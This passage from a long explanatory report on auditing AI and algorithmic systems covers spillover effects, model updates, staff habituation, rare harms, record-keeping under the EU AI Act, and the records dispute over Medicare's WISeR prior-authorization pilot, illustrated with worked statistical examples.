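Suppose 10% of posts in the usual feed come from untrustworthy sources, and the emergency changes cut that to 6%, while the newest-first feed has 8%. A trial during the emergency would correctly find that the algorithm lowers exposure by 2 percentage points, but in an ordinary month the algorithm would raise it by 2 points.

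Guess and colleagues, who had cautioned that a different ranking algorithm might have given different results, defend their study. Their defense is partly right, because their estimate is still valid for the feed Facebook was running at the time. But readers couldn't learn from a general caution that the algorithm changed partway through the study, or in which direction the change pushed the results. Bagchi and colleagues compared periods before and after the changes, so they can't fully separate the effects of Meta's measures from those of other events around the election. To estimate the effect of the usual algorithm, Meta would have had to keep some randomly chosen users on it throughout the emergency, at the risk of showing them more false claims about the vote.

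## Effects that local comparisons miss: spillovers, model updates and rare harms

In the Facebook trial, a decision by Meta changed the control group. An AI system can also change its comparison group, because staff who respond to flagged cases may have less time for everyone else. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome.

### When flagged cases take time from others

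*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* gives an example with 100 people who might request a service. Each person has a 10% chance of requesting it if they aren't flagged and a 60% chance if they are. Suppose the office can serve only ten people and chooses at random when more than ten ask. If it flags the 30 people with the highest scores, it gets 25 requests on average (18 from flagged people and 7 from the rest), so each request has a 40% chance of success.

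| | Nobody flagged | Top 30 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged person's chance of service | – | 24% |
| Unflagged person's chance of service | 10% | 4% |
| People served | 10 | 10 |

A cutoff study would find that a flag raises the chance of service by 20 percentage points. That is correct for one person at the cutoff, given the office's other flags. But the office serves ten people with or without the flags, so if the service helps everyone equally, the total benefit of flagging is zero. Flagging helps overall only if the people served because of a flag gain more from the service than the people they displace, and a cutoff study can't show this because it compares people with nearly the same score.

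The gap also depends on how many people the office flags. It would be 33 points if the office flagged ten people and 12.5 points if it flagged 60, so a small pilot can make a flag look more effective than it would be at full scale. Randomized trials have the same problem. Raji and Liu cite work by Boutilier and colleagues showing that the measured effect of a service depends on how many providers a trial recruits and how it assigns treatment.

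Hospital wards probably face this competition too. *Patients and staff perspectives on hospital ward strain*, a review, cites research in which treatment for hospital-acquired sepsis was up to 3.6 hours later as wards filled up. Fuller wards may differ in other ways that explain the delay, but an alert sent to a busy ward nurse, as at Stanford, could plausibly take some care away from that nurse's other patients.

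An auditor can sometimes use the cutoff to measure the spillover. Dal Torrione, Arduini and Forastiere (2024), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs Under Interference*, prove that an ordinary cutoff analysis still estimates the direct effect, the effect of a person's own treatment with other people's treatments left as they are. To estimate the spillover, they apply the cutoff to the person's neighbors. On a ward, the auditor would compare patients whose nurse has another patient just above the alert threshold with patients whose nurse has another patient just below it.

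One study applied a cutoff method that accounts for spillovers to a Mexican program that paid poor families to keep their children in school. It treated children of the same gender, grade and village as neighbors. A child's own eligibility raised enrollment by about 7 percentage points, and neighbors' eligibility raised it further. Some of the spillover estimates need much more data than an ordinary cutoff study, because the person's score and the neighbors' scores must all be near the cutoff. The auditor also has to know who affects whom. *Regression Discontinuity Design with Spillovers* (2024) shows that if people compete mainly with others who have similar scores, the meaning of even the ordinary estimate depends on how wide that range of scores is compared with the bandwidth.

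### Comparing whole sites and using gradual rollouts

Comparing whole hospitals is simpler. A hospital's total includes both the patients who gained from an alert and those who lost a nurse's attention, so the comparison captures the net effect as long as patients and staff don't move between hospitals.

In Kaiser Permanente's rollout, attention to alerted patients could have harmed others, so Escobar and colleagues also examined 504,889 hospital stays in which the patient never reached the alert threshold. The relative risk of death within 30 days of admission was 0.97 with the program (0.93 to 1.02). About 4.2% of these patients died, so the upper limit allows for roughly 0.8 additional deaths per 1,000 stays. Across all eligible patients, the program avoided an estimated 3.0 deaths per 1,000 (1.2 to 4.8), too many for diverted attention to have canceled the benefit.

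Patients without alerts left the hospital slightly more slowly, with a discharge rate 2% lower (1% to 3%), possibly because alerts diverted staff attention from them. But the rapid response nurses who acted on Kaiser's alerts had no regular patients of their own, so the results provide little evidence that an alert that adds work for ward nurses would be safe for other patients.

The disadvantage of comparing whole sites is that an organization may have only a few. If it introduces a system gradually within each site, the auditor can use the changing share of people covered to estimate the spillover. Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie (2023), in *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out*, start from simple models such as

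$$Y_{it}=\alpha_i+\tau Z_{it}+\eta\sum_{j\in G(i)}Z_{jt}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here Z is 1 once the system is switched on for a person, G(i) is the set of people who affect person i, τ is the direct effect and η is the spillover from each person in G(i). Suppose every nurse has five patients, and switching on alerts for one patient lowers that patient's risk by 8 points and raises the risk of each of the nurse's other four patients by 2 points. Switching on alerts for everyone would then change each patient's risk by −8 + 4 × 2 = 0 points.

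If the hospital switches on every alert at once, the auditor can't separate τ from η. A gradual rollout helps because some patients have alerts while none of their neighbors do, and others have three or four neighbors with alerts. The auditor may not know whether patients compete for a nurse's time or a doctor's, so Boyarsky and colleagues suggest building a model for each possibility and fitting it to all but one stage of the rollout. The auditor tests how well each model predicts the omitted stage, repeats this for every stage, and keeps the model with the smallest average error.

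This procedure outperformed the alternatives in simulations, but it requires the organization to choose at random who gets the system at each stage. The equation above also has no term for changes over time, so a winter surge in illness during the last stage would look like a spillover. Online platforms can use the method more easily than hospitals because they already introduce most changes to a random and growing share of users.

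### When the model or the cutoff changes

A successful alert changes the data that a hospital later uses to retrain its model. Suppose the hospital flags patients with a predicted risk of at least 28%. One group has a risk of 30% without alerts, and nurses' responses to the alerts cut its event rate to 25%. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without accounting for the alerts, the group's predicted risk drops to 25% and its alerts stop. Its event rate then returns to 30%, and the next retraining restores the alerts.

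Earlier patients' outcomes help determine which later patients get treated, which is another form of interference. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues' October 2025 method accounts for this by comparing patients on their scores under every version of the model and cutoff. The researchers call these scores counterfactual risks.

Suppose a clinic refers patients who score at least 15% and updates its model once. Two patients would each score 12% under the old model and 16% under the new one. One arrives before the update and the other after it, so the clinic refers only the second. Because they have the same pair of scores, comparing their outcomes helps show what the referral does. With many updates, each patient has a long list of scores. The method condenses the list into a few numbers, models outcomes with and without treatment, and averages the difference over patients whose latest score is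 near the chosen value.

In the simulation described earlier, where only the cutoff changed, the estimate was very close to the true effect. The other four simulations gave mixed results:

| What changed | Outcome | Estimated effect (95% interval) | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for offering a new drug | Cholesterol, mg/dL | −2.04 (−3.06 to −1.01) | −1.74 |
| Cutoff chosen from the drug's estimated benefit | Cholesterol, mg/dL | −2.95 (−3.90 to −2.01) | −2.70 |
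| Model recalibrated every 100 patients | Cardiovascular events, percentage points | 13.2 (3.9 to 22.5) | 9.0 |
| Model revised to exclude race and gender | Cardiovascular events, percentage points | 12.8 (3.4 to 22.1) | 9.0 |

Every interval contains the true effect, but the estimates are more than 40% too large when the model itself changed. Each row is a single simulated run of 3,000 patients, so chance could explain much of the error. Over 2,000 repetitions, the method had less bias and smaller errors than four alternatives, including a plain comparison and regression adjustment. The alternatives didn't include an ordinary cutoff study of each model version separately, which many auditors would try first, so it isn't clear how much the new method adds.

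The method assumes that patients who arrive at different times are otherwise comparable. If the clinic's general care improves during the year, the second patient in the example would do better even without the referral. The method also assumes that treating one patient doesn't affect another's outcome, which is false when patients compete for staff time. This is a serious limitation for clinics that move their cutoff because they have too few appointments.

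Some updating helps the auditor because it puts similar patients on different sides of the cutoff. But frequent updates can reflect random noise. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues recommend waiting before the first update, making small changes and limiting how often updates happen.

### When staff get used to the system

Even if the model stays the same, staff may respond differently to their hundredth alert than to their first. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, from July 2026, defines four effects that describe such changes. Suppose doctors make the right decision in 70% of cases if they have never had a tool, 76% when they first use it, 72% after six months of using it for every case, and 67% if the hospital then takes it away.

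| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use with no use | +6 points |
| Habituation | Continual use with first use | −4 points |
| Global | Continual use with no use | +2 points |
| Skilling | Removal after continual use with no use | −3 points |

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. A hospital that knew only the global effect might drop the tool. If it knew all four effects, it could look for ways to keep the initial benefit, such as refresher training. The negative skilling effect would be a warning sign that doctors had come to depend on the tool. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance reviewed in the paper dealt with changes in behavior from repeated exposure.

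Trials that randomize case by case, like the one in Dane County, can give a biased estimate of the global effect. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and doctors who always use it become 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. In a long trial that shows the tool in half of cases, they become only 10 points more likely to follow it. Each additional point of agreement raises accuracy by 0.6 points (0.8 − 0.2), so the missing 10 points make the trial understate the tool's benefit by 6 points. If doctors instead grow tired of the tool's mistakes, the trial overstates the benefit.

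A cutoff study has a related weakness, because the same nurses usually treat patients on both sides of the cutoff. If the nurses have learned from a year of alerts to recognize deterioration sooner, patients below the cutoff benefit too, and the difference in outcomes at the cutoff doesn't include that gain. In a staggered rollout, earlier adopters are poor controls for later ones if the system's effects grow with experience.

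The paper proposes a trial in which some staff always have the tool, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it on random dates. This design can estimate all four effects, but it needs many people. In simulations where reliance grew with use, it estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization only above about 175 decision-makers when habits changed a lot, and above about 3,700 when they changed little. The design also requires a fixed algorithm that recommends one decision at a time, which excludes most uses of language models.

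### Harms too rare for a comparison

Suppose an alert system raises the rate of some serious harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 patients. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of patients needed in each is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002, the numerator is about 7.84 × 0.0003 and the denominator is 0.00000001, so n is about 235,000. A cutoff study would need even more, because it has to estimate a line on each side instead of a plain average.

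Gallo and colleagues had about 950 patients near Stanford's cutoff after 22 months. At that rate, the hospital would need about 900 years to collect 470,000 patients. If a harm affects 2 in 10,000 patients, the chance of seeing even one case among the 350 above the cutoff is about 7%. If no cases appeared, the true rate could still be as high as 85 in 10,000. A larger health system doesn't solve the problem either, since Kaiser's 19 hospitals had only 15,487 stays with live alerts.

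Incident investigation is a better tool for rare harms because it can start from a single case. Suppose a patient dies after the software failed to send an alert, and investigators find in the logs that it had treated a missing blood test as a normal result. They can rerun the software with the correct value and see whether it would have sent an alert. They don't need data from thousands of other patients to establish that the fault exists, and the hospital can fix it immediately.

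Finding the fault also makes its harm much easier to detect. If the fault affects one patient in 1,000 and harms 10% of those it affects, it adds only 1 case per 10,000 patients overall. But investigators who know the fault can search the records for the patients it affected. Among 30 such patients, they would expect about three cases of harm, compared with 0.003 at the normal rate. Finding 30 would take about 30,000 patient records, instead of the 470,000 needed to detect the overall increase.

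An investigation can't always show that a patient who died would have survived with an alert, and people report only the incidents they notice. If a system slightly raises the number of deaths that look like ordinary heart failure, people may not think to investigate, and a statistical comparison may not detect the increase either.

### Assistants without a score or a cutoff

A general-purpose assistant may help with tasks as different as summarizing a file and writing a letter. It often produces no score and triggers no particular decision, so there is no cutoff to study. An auditor can still compare organizations before and after they adopt the assistant, using outcomes the organizations already record, such as how long cases take or how often appeals reverse decisions.

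Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, did this for AI coding tools, including both assistants that suggest code and agents that complete longer tasks partly on their own. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work, and cover 718 firms and about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted the tools at different times, so the researchers could use a staggered difference-in-differences design.

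| Measure | Effect of adopting assistants | Effect of adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Saved code changes | +9% | +20% |
| Code submissions for review | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

For agents, the researchers could rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed output, well below the 30% increase in code. They also checked whether firms were completing larger tasks rather than more tasks, and found no change in the time an engineer would be expected to need for the average task. They found no significant effect on employment. Their estimates for agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but a fall of up to 13.8% in engineers remains possible.

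The researchers attribute the gap between code and output to a bottleneck in code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of submissions needed revision. This is a spillover because one engineer's faster coding creates work for another. A comparison of engineers who use agents with colleagues who don't could miss this effect, or even make agents look better if the colleagues were busy reviewing the additional code. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, describes the same pattern in another study, where developers with AI wrote much more code but released comparatively little additional software.

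The design's weakness is that firms chose when to adopt. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on security reviews, legal approval and pilots, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to their growth. That is plausible for the exact month of adoption, but less so for the decision to start the process. A firm might buy coding agents because it is about to launch a product, and its engineers would then write more code anyway. If the firm also reorganized its teams in the same month, the estimate would include the effect of the reorganization. A score cutoff or a software fault gives the auditor a reason to think that similar cases got different treatment, but with voluntary adoption that reason has to come from knowledge of how firms make purchases.

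Adoption is also an imprecise measure of use. In an earlier analysis, Chen and Stratton dated a firm's adoption from the day it started using a business license for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, two coding tools. Some engineers may already have been using personal accounts, and others may ignore the license. Both would make the effect of adoption smaller than the effect of using AI. A manager deciding whether to buy licenses needs to know the effect of adoption, but that effect doesn't measure how much AI changes the work of someone who relies on it every day.

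## Records and powers an auditor needs

Auditors of risk scores and automated decisions often have poor records, and they can't fill most of the gaps later. If a hospital overwrites each score with the next one, nobody can find out which patients were just below the cutoff last spring.

### What to keep

| Design | Records it needs | What goes wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Score cutoff | Every unrounded score with its time; each cutoff and the dates it applied | The auditor can't find the borderline cases |
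| Known assignment rule | Every model version and its dates; all inputs as they stood at the time; the stored recommendation | The rerun algorithm puts the boundary in the wrong place |
| Software fault | The score staff saw, the score they should have seen, the time and cause of the fault | The auditor can't tell which cases the fault affected, or whether it was unrelated to them |
| Rotating reviewers | Each reviewer's identity, the rota, and any swaps or reassignments | Lenient reviewers may simply have had easier cases |
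| Staggered rollout | Planned and actual start dates, the reasons for the order, other changes at each site, several earlier periods of outcomes | A recent bad spell at one site can look like a benefit of the system |
| Bounds | The number of refused cases and everything recorded about them | The auditor doesn't know how wide the range should be |

Every design also benefits from a log of who saw which output, when, and what they decided. The log should include overrides, which can help explain a finding of no effect. Organizations often lack such a log. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes that firms preparing for the EU's AI Act tend to offer an organizational chart as proof of human oversight, but that they need to name the reviewer and show what that person could do and when.

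The auditor also needs outcomes for everyone, including people who were refused. Some of these outcomes don't exist, but many are in another database. If a Medicare contractor refuses a back injection, the patient's later surgery or emergency visit still produces a claim, and someone only has to link that claim to the refusal.

### When only the risk band survives

Organizations often store a category instead of a score, which can ruin a cutoff study. Suppose a hospital sends an alert at scores of 0.60 or more, but its archive shows only whether a patient scored between 0.50 and 0.60 or between 0.60 and 0.70. Serious events occurred in 15% of the lower band and 21% of the upper one. If scores are evenly spaced and risk rises in a straight line, the average scores in the two bands are 0.10 apart, so

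$$21-15=\tau+10s$$

where τ is the alert's effect in percentage points and s is how much risk would rise, without alerts, for each 0.01 of score. That is one equation with two unknowns:

| Rise in risk per 0.01 of score (s) | Implied effect of the alert (τ) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points | +4 points |
| 0.6 points | 0 |
| 1.0 point | −4 points |

The archived data are equally consistent with the alert being harmful, useless or helpful. Data from a million more patients would make the 15% and 21% figures more precise but wouldn't help the auditor tell which of these three effects the alert has. With the original scores, the auditor could estimate s from the patients within each band.

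More bands help a little, because the auditor could fit a line through the band averages on each side of the cutoff, but they would have to assume that the line continues over the last 0.05 to the cutoff. Bands also make it impossible to check whether staff raised scores from 0.599 to 0.601. Rounding scores to two decimals is much less harmful, because neighboring groups are then only 0.01 apart.

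### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these records, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A bank that launches a credit score in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have to follow the logging rules.

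The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Commission's *Article 26* text requires organizations that use these systems to keep the logs under their control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Providers have the same duty, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

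Six months is far too short for most of the studies described earlier. The Wisconsin researchers followed students for more than four years, and Kaiser Permanente's rollout took about three years. A regulator could argue that a suitable period for a dropout warning lasts until graduation, but the organization may reply that data protection law requires it to delete personal records sooner. These articles also don't require anyone to link a logged score to what later happened to the person.

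Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. Under *Article 72*, as reproduced by SpringLex, this monitoring is meant to let the provider check that the system still complies with the Act. A provider can do that by tracking accuracy, without estimating what would have happened if nobody had used the system.

Public bodies have more promising powers. Under the July amendment, authorities that protect fundamental rights can get documentation through the market regulator, which can demand it from the provider or user. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can order access, appoint outside auditors, and require an operator to keep all data needed to assess compliance. An early retention order covering raw scores and model versions could make a cutoff study possible. The amendment also lets organizations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to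 detect and correct bias, and this would help an auditor compare effects between groups. By default, though, the Act doesn't produce data fit for causal estimates.

### Platforms, hiring tools and Medicare contractors

The EU's Digital Services Act covers very large online platforms and search engines. According to Cen and Alur, it requires yearly audits by independent firms and gives researchers special access to data. The audits test whether a platform meets its legal obligations and needn't estimate any effect, so researcher access is more useful. Article 40 reserves this access for vetted researchers studying systemic risks in the EU, who could ask Facebook for the comment scores and thresholds needed to repeat the moderation study in the EU. They could not, however, make the platform randomize anything.

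New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before first use and every year afterwards, with a public summary. Fines reach $1,500 per instance, according to Cen and Alur. The audit compares how a tool treats different groups but doesn't measure the tool's effect on them. Suppose a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women. The published figures would be the same whatever rates recruiters had before the tool. If they used to select 30% of men and 18% of women, the tool narrowed the gap, and if they used to select 30% of each, it created one.

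Federal rules for WISeR, Medicare's pilot of prior authorization, let CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, require the six participating technology companies to report approvals, refusals, decision times, resubmissions and reversals. CMS must also have records of individual decisions, because it pays the companies for each qualifying refusal and makes payment conditional on data about those decisions. Linking these records to claims could show what happened to patients after a refusal. But the reporting measures CMS lists don't include what the software recommended before a clinician looked at the request, and without that nobody can separate the AI's influence from the clinician's.

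### The lawsuit over WISeR's records

Auditors without a regulator's powers often depend on public-records law. On January 29, 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked CMS for records about the pilot. *Freedom of Information Act Request* (Noble, 2026) lists 14 items, including contracts, payment methods, training materials, and tests for accuracy and bias. One item covers monitoring data, but none is specifically for scores or decisions on individual requests. Noble expected the records within 20 working days, and EFF sued on March 25 (EFF, 2026).

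The first batch of records, about 1,000 pages according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), became public on September 8, more than seven months after the request. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) released over 800 more pages on October 27.

The most useful record for an auditor may be a warning from Innovaccer, Ohio's contractor. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until it could add the missing functions. If it did, patients in Ohio initially faced paperwork and delay but no real review, while patients in the other states faced all three. An estimate that averages the six states mixes these treatments. In principle, Ohio's early months could help show how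 much of the fall in injections came from the paperwork alone. But the auditor would need to know exactly when automatic approval began and ended, and a single state provides very little evidence.

EFF also found that two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. One request had waited 83 days. Poor quality scores cut a company's payments by only 5 to 10%, which seems a weak check on the incentive to refuse. Hanson reports that the October records include a letter in which CMS questioned Virtix's pattern of denials. Another, to Arizona's contractor, Zyter, said the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.

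These are good reasons to investigate, but they aren't estimates of harm. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, so 20,000 refusals may involve far fewer patients, some of whom may have got the treatment later. A high refusal rate could mean that the contractor was too strict or that many requests didn't meet Medicare's rules.

EFF's case page lists no request-level data or accuracy test results among the released documents. CMS is still producing records, so some may appear later. But US public-records law doesn't require an agency to create a dataset it doesn't have, and it lets agencies withhold trade secrets and private medical details. Members of Congress have also had to ask for data on how well the pilot works, in a June letter described in Bloomberg Law's *Democrats Press Oz for Transparency on AI Medicare Denials* (2026).

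According to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), EFF doubts that reviewers have the time and authority to overrule the software, while CMS says licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. An auditor can't settle this unresolved dispute from contracts, but a log of the software's recommendation, the minutes a clinician spent on the case and the final decision would help considerably.

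Because medical files are hard to anonymize, giving researchers restricted access to such data is better than publishing it. CMS already shares data this way for some of its other pilots. ResDAC's *CMMI Model Data Sharing (CMDS) Initiative Makes New Model Participation Data Available* describes files, updated quarterly, that show which organizations, doctors and patients took part. A similar file of WISeR decisions would help an auditor more than another thousand pages of emails.

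### Changes an overseer could require

Even perfect records can't provide a fair comparison if the system was introduced without one. An overseer who can't get a full randomized trial can still ask for small changes to how an organization introduces a system.

The easiest power to grant an auditor is the power to set the order of a rollout by lottery, as in the Saudi sepsis trial. Most sites have to wait anyway because installers can't be everywhere at once, and managers usually don't know yet whether the system works. If they do know it works, they have a fair reason to start with the sites in most trouble. They can also put the neediest sites in a first group and draw lots within it. The bigger limitation is having few sites. If three of six hospitals start early, there are only 20 possible draws, so those three would have a 5% chance of improving more than all the others even if the system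 had no effect. With five early starters out of ten, the chance is 0.4%.

In a tie-breaker design, everyone with a clearly high score gets the treatment, nobody with a clearly low score does, and a lottery decides for those in between. The auditor can then compare treated and untreated people in the middle band directly, without fitting lines or assuming continuity, and the result covers the whole band instead of a single score.

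It also needs fewer cases than a plain cutoff. Suppose scores are evenly spread around the cutoff, outcomes rise in a straight line with the score, and the treatment has the same effect on everyone. If a lottery decides for the middle share Δ of cases, and the auditor fits one model to all of them, the sample needed, relative to a full lottery, is

$$\frac{1}{1-\tfrac34(1-\Delta^2)^2}$$

A plain cutoff (Δ = 0) needs four times as many cases as a full lottery. Randomizing the middle fifth of cases reduces that to 3.2 times, and randomizing the middle half reduces it to 1.7 times.

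One objection to a tie-breaker, which assigns alerts by lottery near the cutoff, is that someone who scores 0.62 may lose an alert that the old cutoff of 0.60 would have triggered. In reply, someone at 0.58 gains one, so the total number of alerts stays about the same, and few models are accurate enough to determine which of the two needs it more. This reply is much weaker if the law entitles everyone above the cutoff to a benefit. The tie-breaker would then have to limit the lottery to people below the cutoff and give the benefit to everyone above it.

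A holdout group is a small random share of cases that stay on the old procedure after launch. It lets the auditor keep measuring the effect as the vendor updates the model and staff get used to it. But a 5% holdout needs about five times as many cases in total as an even split to detect the same effect. For the hospital alert that cut events from 30% to 25%, that means roughly 13,000 flagged patients instead of 2,500, although only about 660 of them would go without alerts.

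It is hard to justify withholding a system that staff believe saves lives, even from 660 people. The organization can reduce the problem by fixing an end date and letting an independent committee stop the holdout early if the benefit becomes clear. The objection is much weaker where the system might cause harm, because the holdout group could be better off without it. WISeR's contractors could have clinicians decide a random 5% of requests without seeing the software's output. Every patient would still get a review, and comparing those decisions with the rest would isolate the software's effect.

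An organization can also run a score silently for a few months before launch, storing the results without showing them to anyone. This doesn't replace a comparison group, but it lets the auditor run a placebo test like Stanford's and test the score's accuracy before alerts start changing outcomes. It also identifies earlier patients who would have triggered an alert, which made Kaiser's comparison possible.

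During silent running, a system may produce a correct warning about a dying patient, and nobody will see it. But before launch, nobody knows how often the warnings are right, and patients still get ordinary care. A sensible compromise is to show staff any extremely high score and exclude those patients from the study. Silence becomes harder to justify as evidence of accuracy builds up, so the end date should be fixed in advance.

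### Who chooses the question and holds the data

An organization can influence an audit's result without altering the data, by choosing the estimand. For example, CMS's formula for paying WISeR's contractors multiplies the number of refused requests that never led to a paid claim by the average past payment, then subtracts a percentage for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway. If a contractor refuses 200 requests, none of which leads to a paid claim, the average payment is $2,000, and Medicare used to refuse 3% of claims, the formula gives savings of $388,000.

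If 50 of those patients have another treatment costing $1,500 each, Medicare saves $75,000 less than that. If doctors stop submitting 100 requests because of the paperwork, it saves $194,000 more. Neither changes the formula's result. The formula may be a reasonable way to pay a contractor, but it would be a poor measure of the pilot's effects, and it leaves out patients' health. CMS has promised a separate independent evaluation covering total costs and quality of care. CMS commissions that evaluation and will use it to decide whether to expand its own program, so outsiders should also be able to get the data and ask different questions.

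Who controls the data matters as much as which question the auditor asks. A company worried about trade secrets can run the auditor's code on its own servers, but it could still leave out unfavorable cases. The auditor should check the number of records against a source the company doesn't control, such as court dockets or insurance claims. Better still, a regulator or university could hold a copy of the records from the start.

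Registering an analysis plan in advance limits selective reporting. An analyst with five outcomes and four bandwidths can produce 20 estimates. If the system has no effect and the estimates are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Estimates from the same patients are correlated, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%. A plan that names the main outcome, the comparison and the rule for choosing the bandwidth makes it obvious when someone reports only the best result.

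Registering an analysis plan works less well with old data because the analyst may have already seen the results. The organization holding the data can reduce this problem by releasing outcomes only after the auditor has filed the plan. The auditor should commit to publishing whatever the result and explain any later changes to the plan. None of this fixes a badly chosen estimand, so the overseer should approve the question before the audited organization registers anything.

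The plan should also state who has to prove what. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis of a statistical test to a legal presumption. In the Welsh study of kidney alerts, the interval for the effect on hospital patients' death rate ran from a fall of 3.1 percentage points to a rise of 4.7. The alerts would pass if the regulator presumes that a system is safe until someone proves harm, but fail if the operator has to rule out a rise of 2 points or more. The regulator should choose the standard before seeing the interval, and should probably make it stricter for software that can deny people care or liberty than for software that sorts messages.
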